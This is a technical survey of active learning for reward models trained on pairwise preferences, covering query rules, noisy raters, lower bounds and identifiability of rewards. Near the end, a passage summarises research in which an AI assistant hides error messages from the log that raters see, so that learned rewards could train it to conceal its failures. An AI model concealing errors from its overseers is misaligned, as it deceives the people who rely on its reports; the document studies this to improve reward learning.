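The algorithms that come close to the lower bounds are mostly too slow for large language models. Developers who choose their comparisons use simpler rules, with weaker guarantees or none. In experiments these rules usually beat random choice, but the gain varies a lot. Some studies report needing a tenth as many labels, while others find little difference or even worse results. Few of the experiments used labels from people.

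### Four ways to choose a question

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose estimated rewards are closest. In the length example, it keeps picking pairs near the current estimate of the ideal length.

For ensemble disagreement, the developer trains several reward models, for instance on different random samples of the same labels, and asks for labels on the pairs where the models disagree most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) scores each pair as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that prefer the first answer. The score is highest when the models are evenly split.

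Information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. With an ensemble, we can estimate it as

$$\text{gain} \;=\; H(\bar p)\;-\;\text{average of } H(p_m),$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to the first answer winning, $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. The first term is the total uncertainty about what the rater will say. The second is the part that would remain if the learner knew which model was right.

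D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planned experiments. For a linear reward, the weights that fit the answers reasonably well form an ellipsoid, and the learner chooses questions that shrink its volume as much as possible. This amounts to maximising the determinant of the information matrix

$$M=\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,z_s z_s^{\top},$$

where $z_s$ is the feature vector of the $s$-th pair and $p_s$ the predicted probability that its first answer wins. The factor $p_s(1-p_s)$ is 0.25 for a tie and only 0.045 for a reward difference of 3. Some designs leave this factor out, and *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that they may then choose the wrong questions. A close relative is the rule in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), which asks about the pair with the widest confidence interval.

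### Why the questions drift towards noise

The lecture slides *Active Learning* call active learning "noise-seeking", because learners move quickly to the decision boundary, where noise is often worst. For comparisons, this follows from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the pairs on the boundary are near-ties and so have the noisiest labels. In the earlier example, reward differences range evenly from 0 to 3.5, and raters pick the worse answer 19% of the time. If a learner with good estimates asks only about the closest tenth of the pairs, the raters will pick the worse answer 46% of the time.

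A question that splits raters evenly can still be useful. Two answers can have equal rewards because they are almost the same, or because one is more accurate and the other clearer. In the second case, the raters' choices show how they weigh accuracy against clarity, which matters for many other pairs. D-optimal design distinguishes these cases because $z$ is close to zero in the first and large in the second.

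*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks a language model whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The paper's rule for choosing comparisons ranks "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair and "positive" against "Neutral" as the most informative.

### Uncertainty that more labels would remove

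A learner's prediction of a rater's next answer can be uncertain for two reasons. Its estimate of the reward may still be poor, which more labels would fix. Or the estimate may be good, but raters are evenly split. Statisticians call the first kind epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric.

Suppose ten reward models estimate, for each of three pairs, the chance that the first answer wins. For the first pair, five models give 51% and five give 49%. For the second, five give 90% and five give 10%. For the third, all ten give 95%.

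| Score | Known near-tie (51% or 49%) | Models disagree (90% or 10%) | Clear pair (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Vote split, $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance of the predicted probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.0003 | 0.53 | 0 |

Neither uncertainty sampling, which uses the average, nor a count of votes distinguishes the first two pairs. The other two scores clearly favour the second pair. More labels would eventually settle even the near-tie, but by Hoeffding's inequality this could take about 15,000 labels, and a mistake there would do almost no harm.

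Both of the better scores depend on the ensemble. If all its models share a limitation, they can agree and be wrong. For the rater with one ideal length for factual questions and another for programming, reward models that allow only a single length threshold will all settle on about the same one, given enough labels, and their agreement will hide the 9% of pairs they get wrong.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) raises the related worry that approximate uncertainty estimates are biased in large language models. Its method selects for epistemic uncertainty but also favours prompts unlike those already chosen, so that the learner does not rely on these estimates alone.

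Which uncertainty the learner can remove also depends on what it knows about the rater. If two groups of raters have opposite tastes, their answers look like coin flips to a learner that doesn't know who is answering.

### Early experiments with perfect labels

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. With 700 human labels per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the programmed reward. The learner chose clips on which its ensemble of models disagreed most.

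Christiano and colleagues tested this rule by replacing it with random choice. A program supplied the labels instead of people, always picking the clip with the higher programmed reward. It gave 700 labels per robot task (averaged over five runs) and 5,500 per Atari game (over three). In some tasks, the disagreement rule did worse than random choice. The labels contained no errors, so noise cannot be the reason. They call their rule "a crude approximation" and would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer.

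The timing of the questions mattered too. When the learner collected all its labels at the start of training, the reward model had no labels for behaviour that appeared later. On Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

*LEMUR* (2026) reports a similar test with simulated teachers. Picking the most uncertain pairs of clips from a pool ten times larger than needed gave a modest gain over random choice, which achieved most of the possible performance. The amount of behaviour in each clip mattered more than which clips the learner picked.

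### Tenfold savings with simulated raters

The largest reductions in the number of comparisons needed come from experiments in which a reward model simulates the rater. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) fitted such a model to Anthropic's human preference data and sampled each answer according to its Bradley–Terry probability. Two answers about the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time, so this simulated rater was noisier than most of the human groups described earlier.

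For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 answers. The active learner chose two for a simulated rater to compare, while the passive learner took two at random. To measure progress, the experiment had each learner's reward model pick the best of 100 answers to a new prompt. The simulated rater then compared that answer with an ordinary one from the same language model.

The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws a reward model at random from an ensemble and picks the candidate answer that model scores highest, then keeps drawing models until one scores a different answer highest. Both answers in the pair therefore have some chance of being the best. With this rule, the learner needed about 3,000 labels to reach the level that the passive learner reached with 30,000.

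A rule that picked the pair with the most variable predictions did well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it wasted labels on answers already known to be poor. Their explanation agrees with the theory of duelling bandits, in which a learner that only has to find a good answer can ignore near-ties among the bad ones.

They also followed one pair of answers to a test prompt, for which the simulated rater prefers the first answer 57.5% of the time. Double Thompson sampling got this pair wrong for a while, then got it right. Determining the preference directly could take up to about 270 judgments of this pair. The learner's queries did not include test prompts, so it had to infer the preference from other comparisons.

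Asghari and colleagues scaled the approach to a language model with nine billion parameters, again with a Bradley–Terry rater simulated by a larger model. Their learner updates the language model after every 64 labels. It generates sixteen answers to each prompt and gets a label for the pair with the most variable predictions. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched conventional training with 200,000.

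That comparison changes both how pairs are chosen and which model produces the answers. The conventional method collects all its labels on answers from the original language model, while the new one keeps comparing answers from the improved model. A fairer baseline for the query rule would also update continually but pick two of the sixteen answers at random. Asghari and colleagues ran this version and conclude that continual updating and choosing pairs both help a great deal, but their tenfold figure measures the combined effect.

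The continual updates may also explain why the variance rule did well here after losing to double Thompson sampling in 2024. Once the language model has improved, even its random candidates are fairly good, so the rule wastes fewer labels on poor ones.

### Smaller gains with other artificial raters

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the rater. When it labelled a sample of 50 pairs twice, its two labels matched more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. They trained two language models, each with about 800 million parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to the preferences without a separate reward model. One model completed film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarised Reddit posts.

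In each round, the learner chose 128 prompts from a few thousand, with one pair of answers per prompt. The most successful simple rule chose the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. DPO makes its biggest corrections where the model is confidently wrong, and this rule finds many such cases.

Over nine runs, chosen comparisons did not clearly beat random ones with the first 128 labels. With 256 labels, the film review model beat its untrained version 82% of the time using chosen comparisons and 76% using random ones. By 768 labels, the gap had narrowed, with rates of 90% and 88%. After 512 labels, the summary model beat human-written summaries 60% of the time using chosen comparisons and 56% using random ones. Choosing prompts by how much the model's own answers varied worked little better than choosing them at random.

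Interpolating between the film review results suggests that 256 chosen labels were as useful as about 450 random ones, which is less than a twofold saving. With human raters, the rule might do worse. Suppose the model is right on 95% of the pairs where it predicts a large difference, and raters make mistakes on 5% of them. DPO would make its largest corrections in response to labels that contradict the model, and half of those labels would be mistakes.

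Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, took their labels from PairRM, an existing reward model. They estimated uncertainty only for the last layer of their own reward model, which takes much less compute than training an ensemble. The learner combined two goals, comparing strong answers with each other and making comparisons whose outcome it could not predict.

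After 1,400 chosen comparisons, Cercola and colleagues' reward model predicted 59.7% of PairRM's preferences correctly, against 56.1% with random pairs. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.2 points. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run each. The model trained on random pairs did worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, which suggests that chance accounts for part of the gap. They also report the result for the best of five settings.

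### Human labels

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on recorded human choices from HH-RLHF. They kept a language model fixed and trained only a linear reward on top of it, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 random splits of the data, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random choice and four other rules did.

D-optimal design did well early on and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but ended close to the greedy rule, which combines the criteria behind both methods.

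Zhao and Jun also tested how well the reward models select good answers. Each model picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule did better than every other rule under both scoring models, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Each pair in this dataset has one recorded label, so a learner that selects a mislabelled pair cannot ask about it again, though it could with a simulated rater. The greedy rule's advantage therefore does not depend on repeating questions. But the test labels contain errors too, so the measured accuracy understates how often the reward model is right, and the experiment cannot separate the rater's mistakes from the model's.

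Uncertainty sampling did much worse than random choice in a synthetic test. Zhao and Jun built 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty had reward differences between 0.61 and 1. The other forty were nearly alike and had differences of only 0.045 to 0.09, so under the Bradley–Terry model raters would choose wrongly on them 48% to 49% of the time. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on these forty pairs, which revealed little about the other features. Even after 20,000 labels, it confirmed the order of far fewer pairs than random choice did.

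### More wrong labels, or worse ones?

Noise could hurt uncertainty sampling in two ways. The learner may collect more wrong labels because it asks about examples that labelers often get wrong, or wrong labels near the decision boundary may do more damage than the same number elsewhere. Repeating hard questions or passing them to experts addresses the first problem, but the second would be a fault in the query rule itself.

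Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tried to separate the two effects by simulating labelling mistakes in three public datasets, about breast tumours, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. Uy started a logistic regression with 20 correct labels, then added labels five at a time, up to 120, choosing them either at random or by uncertainty sampling. Uy repeated this over 100 random splits of each dataset.

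In one condition, every label had the same chance of being wrong, and in another, the chance was higher for harder examples. A separate random forest determined which examples were hard, so the learner's own boundary did not affect the noise. Average error rates ran from 2.5% to 30%, and no label's chance of being flipped reached 45%, so the noise was bounded in both conditions.

With correct labels, uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) by 1.8 percentage points for tumours, 1.5 for banknotes and 1.1 for telescope signals, averaged over the whole learning curve. The advantage was largest when labels were scarce. For tumours, it peaked at 2.5 points with 35 labels and fell to 0.3 points with 400.

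Concentrating the mistakes on hard examples reduced this advantage on the tumour data. At six of the eight error rates, the advantage was 0.8 to 1.3 points smaller than with evenly spread mistakes. There was no reliable difference on the other two datasets. Averaged over the learning curve, uncertainty sampling still beat random choice on all three datasets, even at an error rate of 30%.

To test whether it matters where the mistakes fall, Uy then adjusted the rate of the evenly spread mistakes until the learner collected about as many wrong labels as it did when hard examples were noisier. If errors near the boundary do more harm, the learner should still do worse when the mistakes fall on hard examples. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 24 comparisons showed this. In two comparisons on the telescope data, accuracy was higher when the mistakes fell on hard examples, by 1.4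 points at an error rate of 10% and 1.9 points at 15%.

Uy does not identify the cause of this reversal. One possibility is that some examples close to the logistic regression's boundary are easy for the random forest. Noise that increases with difficulty would leave most of those labels correct, while evenly spread noise would corrupt them as often as any other labels.

The results don't support the idea that errors near the boundary are always worse, but they don't rule it out. Uy matched the number of wrong labels only on average and only at the end of each run. The errors also came from a formula, and none of the data were preferences.

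Uy also found that, on the telescope data with correct labels, uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy but worsened the ranking of examples. When Uy allowed 10% of background events to pass as signals, the share of real signals that the classifier found was 9.2 percentage points lower than with random sampling. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of many answers relies on its ranking, so a test of pairwise accuracy alone could miss a similar loss.

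### A lift of a few per cent

Similar gains appear on larger image collections. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) trained an image classifier on three standard datasets, adding 500 labels per round up to 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000. They added no label noise and repeated every experiment 20 times. Active learning raised average accuracy by only 1% to 4% over random sampling. Randomly altering the training images, or starting from a network already trained on other images, raised it by up to 60%.

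Active learning still helps when these techniques are used. When Werner and colleagues combined the best of them, several query rules beat random sampling by a small but statistically significant margin, though no rule was clearly the best. Rules based only on the variety of the examples did not reliably beat random sampling. Retraining after every round also takes much more computation, because it means training the classifier 20 to 60 times instead of once.

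A small gain in accuracy can correspond to a much larger percentage saving in labels. Suppose random sampling gives an accuracy of 80% and active learning raises this by 2%, to 81.6%. The error rate falls from 20% to 18.4%. If the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of labels, random sampling needs about 18% more labels to match active learning. If the error shrinks as $1/n^{1/4}$, random sampling needs about 40% more. Both savings are far from exponential, even though nobody had corrupted the labels.

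### Do the results fit the theory?

The lower bounds describe the hardest problems of each kind, so a good result on one dataset cannot contradict them. A proper test would measure how the number of labels grows as the target error shrinks, or how the number of labels saved changes with the noise rate. The language model experiments above each kept the noise at one level, and most report accuracy or win rates at a few numbers of labels.

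Dwaracherla and colleagues come closest to such a test. An agreement rate of 62% corresponds to a noise rate $\nu$ between 26% and 38%. Under arbitrary noise, the worst-case saving is about $1/\nu$, or roughly three- to fourfold, which is less than the tenfold saving observed. For a smooth Bradley–Terry rater, the theory allows a larger saving, because an active learner needs about $n^{2/3}$ labels where a passive one needs $n$. At $n = 30{,}000$, the saving is 31-fold. These figures ignore constants and concern classification errors, not win rates, so the measured saving is compatible with the theory but hardly confirms it. The saving also seemed to grow with the number of labels, as the formula predicts, though Dwaracherla and colleagues call their curves inconclusive.

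Asghari and colleagues go much further and project a thousandfold saving at a million labels. By the same formula, the saving grows with the square root of the number of active labels, so going from 20,000 to a million would turn a tenfold saving into about a 70-fold one. The thousandfold projection extends two fitted curves far beyond the data. If it proves right, much of the gain will probably come from the weakness of the conventional method, which includes no comparisons between the better answers.

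Differences in noise also don't explain why the gains vary so much between studies. Christiano and colleagues had perfect labels and found that choosing comparisons sometimes made results worse. Muldrew and colleagues had a fairly consistent rater and saved less than half of the labels. The tenfold saving came with a very noisy rater. The learner in that experiment had 100 answers to choose from for every prompt and could use tens of thousands of labels, while Muldrew and colleagues' learner had one pair per prompt and fewer than a thousand labels. Having more answers and labels probably mattered more than the noise did.

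Uy did vary the noise rate, and uncertainty sampling still beat random sampling, as the theory of bounded noise would suggest. But we can't tell from gains of one or two points in accuracy whether the number of labels needed grows logarithmically or only a little more slowly than with random sampling.

The two studies with the largest savings used simulated raters that meet the theory's most favourable assumptions. These raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and each answer is an independent draw, so asking again always helps. Asking again helps less when a person has misunderstood the question, because they will usually give the same wrong answer.

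## Which rater errors cannot be removed by asking more?

The lower bounds in the earlier sections all give a finite number of labels for a given accuracy, even when raters are almost evenly split. But some errors remain no matter how many labels the learner collects. If a rater always repeats a mistake, the learner gains no more from asking that rater the same question ten times than from asking it once.

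A reward is identifiable if every other reward would lead raters to answer differently on at least one pair. (Rewards that differ only by a constant count as the same.) If two rewards lead to the same answers on every pair, the learner can't tell them apart, no matter how many labels it collects or how well it chooses its questions.

### Persistent errors

An error is persistent if the rater repeats it whenever asked the same question. The learner then has to get its evidence from other pairs.

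*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies how well a learner can rank items when asking about the same pair again always returns the same answer. The $n$ items have a true order. Each answer is correct with probability at least $1/2+\gamma$ for some fixed $\gamma$, and errors on different pairs are independent. One of the paper's examples is a football league, where nobody can replay a match to check the result. The learner looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers.

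Suppose the items are chatbot answers, and two of them are $k$ places apart in the true order. Swapping them in the ranking reverses its predictions for their own comparison and for both comparisons with each of the $k-1$ answers in between. If all the other answers are in the right place, the learner in effect decides the order of these two by a majority vote of $2k-1$ comparisons. At a flip rate of 16%, this vote is wrong 16% of the time for neighbours, 7% for answers two places apart, and 0.4% for answers six places apart. The only evidence about the order of neighbours is their own comparison, which the learner can't repeat.

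Braverman and Mossel proved that, with high probability, every item in the best ranking of $n$ items is within a constant times $\log n$ places of its true position. The displacements add up to at most a constant times $n$, so the average displacement is bounded by a constant, however long the list.

This is a good result if the aim is to order most pairs correctly. The number of pairs in the wrong order never exceeds the total displacement. If 1,000 answers are off by one place on average, at most 1,000 of the roughly 500,000 pairs are in the wrong order, which is 0.2%, even though 16% of the comparisons were wrong. The remaining mistakes are all between answers fairly close together in the ranking.

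On the order of $n\log n$ comparisons are enough, so the learner doesn't need to compare every pair. If it could repeat questions and get independent answers, the same order of comparisons would give a perfect ranking. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, proved that with persistent errors no algorithm can improve on either of Braverman and Mossel's bounds by more than a constant factor. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) explains the logarithm by showing that any algorithm has a chance of more than $1/n$ of putting the top item below one that belongs on the order of $\log n$ places further down.

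Computing the ranking used to be the harder part. Geissmann and colleagues calculated that the exponent in Braverman and Mossel's running time includes a term of about $110{,}525/(1-2\eta)^4$, which is over 500,000 at a flip rate of 16%. Their own algorithm takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps for flip rates below one quarter, the same order as sorting with perfect answers.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail with human raters. Braverman and Mossel note that they can relax it, as long as each judgment is still more likely right than wrong by the margin $\gamma$ whatever the other judgments are. But a rater who misses a mistake in a fluent answer will probably overrate that answer in every comparison. If the rater treats it as three places better than it is, all the comparisons fit a single ranking with that answer three places too high, so the learner cannot detect the error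 from them.

### A bias that looks like a preference

If only one rater makes the mistake, asking other people will reveal it. This stops working when most raters share the bias.

Suppose a fifth of the questions are technical. For each, the learner can give either a confident answer with a subtle error or a careful, correct answer, and 73% of raters choose the confident one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the raters act as if the confident answer's reward were higher by 1. This preference has at least two possible explanations.

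| | Raters are misled by confidence | People value confidence |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage of the confident answer | −1 | +1 |
| Raters' error in its favour | +2 | 0 |
| Advantage that raters act on | +1 | +1 |
| Share of raters who choose it | 73% | 73% |

The two explanations predict the same answers to every question the learner could ask, so the answers provide no evidence about which is right. In the coin problem, each answer provided a little. A learner that picks the right explanation 90% of the time when raters are misled will pick the wrong one 90% of the time when they are not.

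The guarantees for arbitrary noise don't help, because they only compare the learner's rule with the rule in its class that best predicts the labels. Under both explanations, that rule chooses the confident answer, and active learning only reduces the number of labels needed to find it. If raters are misled, a learner can have an excess error of zero and still choose the worse answer on a fifth of all questions.

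Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, combined both kinds of limit in one bound. They measure how much the noisy labels reveal about the true ones by the relative signal strength. With two possible labels, this is how far the noisy probability lies from one half on the correct side, divided by the same distance for the true label. If the true label is certain and raters get it right 84% of the time, the strength is $0.34/0.5 = 0.68$. If most raters choose the wrong label, it is zero. Suppose the strength exceeds $\kappa$ except on a share $b$ of the examples. For any method that learns from $n$ random noisy labels, there is then a problem on which its average excess error, now measured against the true labels, is at least

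$$\frac{b}{2}+\frac{c}{\kappa\sqrt n}$$

for some constant $c$. The second term shrinks as the learner collects more labels, and the first does not. With $b = 20\%$, the first term is 10 percentage points. A learner could get down to this by guessing on the affected questions, if it knew which they were. Zhu and colleagues also proved that a learner that simply ignores the noise ends up with an excess error of at most $b$, provided its class contains the rule that best predicts the noisy labels.

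The bounded and Tsybakov noise conditions rule out the problem by assuming that every flip rate is below one half. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that under this assumption, when errors depend only on the example, a method that eventually finds the best rule for the noisy labels also finds the best rule for the true ones. Predicting labels is then the same task as learning values, which is no longer true when most raters are wrong about some questions.

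### Behaviour alone does not determine a reward

A learner might hope to infer both the raters' values and their biases from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could do this by knowing what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases.

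For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour for every reward. But the theorem depends on allowing every conceivable planner, including ones that nobody would consider a description of a person.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot exclude such explanations in the usual way, by preferring simpler ones. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A rater who wants good answers and usually picks them behaves identically to one who wants bad answers but systematically acts against that wish. Reversing two signs turns the program for one into the program for the other, so the programs have nearly the same length. The explanation that the rater wants nothing and merely carries out a fixed list of actions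 is also very short.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in any reasonable programming language, this last explanation is about as short as an explanation of the behaviour can be. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is clearly longer, citing, for example, disagreement between people and cultures about what is rational. They proved only that the explanation in which the rater wants bad answers is about as long as the sensible one. Even a small difference in length matters, because the standard way of preferring simple explanations halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length. If the sensible explanation were ten bits shorter than its reversal, it would be about a thousand times as probable. The proof allows such a gap in either direction, so simplicity might favour the sensible explanation, but this isn't guaranteed. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude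 that the learner needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observing them.

The Bradley–Terry model is one such assumption. Raters who follow it choose the better answer more often than not, which rules out a rater who acts against their own wishes. It also assumes that the misled raters in the example with technical questions don't exist.

### When raters see only part of the picture

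If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and see everything that matters, their choice probabilities determine all differences in reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that raters see everything that matters. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log, from which the assistant can hide error messages. The rater forms a belief about what happened and chooses according to the expected reward under that belief.

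"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that some ambiguity can remain even if the learner has unlimited comparisons and knows exactly what raters believe. For example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If raters consider the two cases equally likely and their choices imply an average value of 3, the cases could be worth 3 each, or 1 and 5. A learner that infers the wrong pair of values may train the assistant to hide its errors.

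The ambiguity sometimes disappears, as in a second example where the assistant can produce a long log that raters dislike. The other rewards that fit the raters' choices equally well can't be written as a sum of per-step values, so a learner restricted to such sums can recover the true reward.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure how much the remaining ambiguity matters. They consider every reward that fits the feedback and choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss. In a small simulation, a person has preferences over three objects on a road, and the learner must estimate how much she prefers one route to another. Six pieces of feedback leave possible values from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, is wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true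 value was 0.39.

The main theorem guarantees that the algorithm gets within any chosen $\epsilon$ of this smallest worst-case loss. It assumes that some reward satisfies all the feedback by a margin, and the smaller the margin, the more data the algorithm needs. More data of the same kind shrinks $\epsilon$ but not the 0.82. To reduce the 0.82, the learner needs feedback that rules out more rewards.

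The theorem also assumes that all feedback is true of the target reward, so it covers missing information but not false information. If the learner treats "the confident answer is better" as a fact when raters were misled, it rules out the true reward and the guarantee doesn't apply. The learner could instead allow for raters overstating the confident answer's advantage by between 0 and 2. The true advantage then lies between −1 and 1, with a midpoint of 0, and the learner can't tell which answer is better however many more ratings it collects.

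### Bias in rare contexts

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tried to prove a lower bound for raters who are biased only on a small share $\alpha$ of prompts. There are two possible worlds, and on these hard prompts a different answer is better in each. Raters favour the better answer with probability $1/2+\gamma$ in the first world and $1/2-\gamma$ in the second. On all other prompts they choose at random. Let $G$ be the average loss from acting as if the wrong world were the real one. Gaikwad concludes that after $n$ questions, the learner's expected loss in the less favourable world is at least about

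$$\frac{G}{4}\,e^{-8\alpha\gamma^2 n}.$$

The proof doesn't fit this setup. Suppose answer A is better in the first world and B is better in the second. Raters choose A with probability $1/2+\gamma$ in the first world. In the second they choose B with probability $1/2-\gamma$, so they still choose A with probability $1/2+\gamma$. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, as with the confident answers, so the loss need not shrink however many labels are collected. If the stakes are equal in the two worlds, the loss stays at $G/2$ or more in at least one of them.

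The proof instead compares labels that favour A with labels that favour B. Raters then tend to choose the better answer in both cases, so their errors are ordinary noise, and the formula contains the same $8\gamma^2$ as the coin problem. The bound falls exponentially with $n$, so it does not support the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". The raters are also an odd model of rare bias, since they are informative only on the hard prompts.

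Gaikwad also argues that an oracle that flags the hard prompts overcomes the limit. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the lower bound for reducing the loss to 1% of $G$ is about 800 questions. With the oracle, the learner looks through about 4,600 prompts and requests labels for about 230 of them. The number of prompts and the lower bound both grow as $1/(\alpha\gamma^2)$, so the comparison doesn't show that the oracle makes a difference. In the setup as defined, a majority vote on the flagged prompts would choose the worse answer in the second world. The flag would be useful if the learner could pass those prompts to someone without the bias.

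### Assumptions that make the reward identifiable

The strongest impossibility results allow people to err in any way, but learning might be possible under weak assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) first assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. A person could still act against their own wishes under this assumption, so the paper also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and can study their biases there.

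They tested both versions on simulated people who moved around small grids and had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the learner needed a neural network to imitate planning, and the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

A developer could also model the raters' biases. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), small errors in such a model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, under certain conditions that seemed to hold for several simulated biases. Lang and colleagues proved a similar result for errors in modeling what raters believe, provided an exact model would leave no ambiguity. A known bias can even help reveal a person's preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away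 from a hole whichever of two nearby prizes is larger, while an optimist risks heading for the larger one.

Changing how the learner asks can also help. *BayesJudge* (2026) shows that if a judge always sees two answers in the same order, we cannot separate the judge's preference from a habit of favouring one position. For the earlier rater who adds 0.5 to whichever answer comes first, asking in both orders gives differences of −0.3 and 0.7. These average to the true 0.2, provided the habit is equally strong in both orders.

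Several raters' answers can be used to estimate their error rates if their errors are independent given the correct answer and they are right more often than wrong. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) relies on the second requirement to correct the errors of two or more human coders. Without it, raters who are right 84% of the time would be indistinguishable from raters who are wrong 84% of the time when the correct labels are reversed. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes the first requirement, so that errors only have to be independent for a given example and its annotation conditions, which allows some questions to be harder than others. The raters who favour confident answers can meet this weaker requirement, since each may err independently on a given question, but they fail the second because they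 are wrong 73% of the time.

The evidence for these assumptions is limited. The tests of learned and misspecified biases used simulated people with biases the researchers had chosen. Raters often agree with researchers, which suggests that they tend to be right on typical questions, but their preferences for flattery and broken web links show that this isn't true of every question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions also shift many raters' answers in the same direction.

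### A few trusted answers

The most direct remedy is to get some answers from people who don't share the bias, such as experts with time to check the facts. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) justifies using clean labels because noisy ones alone are not enough in general. In the example with technical questions, experts who follow the Bradley–Terry model would choose the careful answer 73% of the time under the first explanation and 27% under the second. Even a million ordinary ratings could not identify the right explanation, but the majority of 11 expert answers does so with 95% confidence.

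A few expert answers are enough because one explanation covers every technical question. If each question had its own unrelated bias, the learner would need expert answers for all of them. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) makes the general point that untrusted data can't reduce the amount of trusted data a learner needs unless we assume something about the untrusted data.

The assumption can be quite weak if there are enough raters. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies $n$ yes-or-no questions where each rater answers only $r$ of them and most raters may be unreliable or even malicious. Its method needs only a constant number of true answers, but it also needs more than $n^r$ raters. For 1,000 questions and two answers per rater, that is over a million people.

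A developer also has to decide which raters to trust. Jha compared the judgments of the researchers who created MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, with those of experts recruited to judge the same answers. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Chance may explain some of these reversals, but where the groups really do want different things, the data doesn't determine which group to trust, so the developer has to choose.

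Expert answers are also noisy and cost more than ordinary ones, so the learner has to choose carefully which questions to send to experts. The earlier bounds then apply to the expert answers, where $d$ measures the complexity of the set of biases the developer wants to allow for. Detecting a single bias towards confidence takes a handful of answers, but detecting one that depends on a hundred features of the question may take thousands.

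## Can other kinds of question lower the cost of noise?

The lower bounds apply to a learner that must predict a label for every example, asks only about single examples from its pool, and cannot choose who answers. A developer can change each of these conditions. Some changes restore the exponential saving, at least in theory, but noise often removes part of the gain, and several changes require more from the raters.

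### Declining to predict

In the coin problem, the learner needs many labels because it must choose between two almost equally likely labels. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy let it decline to choose, with a penalty of $1/2-p$ for each example it declines. With $p = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.49, slightly less than the average penalty for a random guess.

In their one-example case, the better rule has an error rate of $1/2-\varepsilon$. A learner that declines pays $1/2-p$, so its excess error is

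$$\left(\tfrac12-p\right)-\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)=\varepsilon-p,$$

which is below $\varepsilon$ for every positive $p$. The learner meets its target without requesting a single label. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a majority vote would need about 680,000.

Their general theorem covers every distribution, with no assumption about the noise. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule in the class, a learner that may decline needs at most on the order of

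$$\frac{d\,\theta_{\mathrm{dis}}}{p^2}\,\log^2\frac{d}{p\,\varepsilon\,\delta}$$

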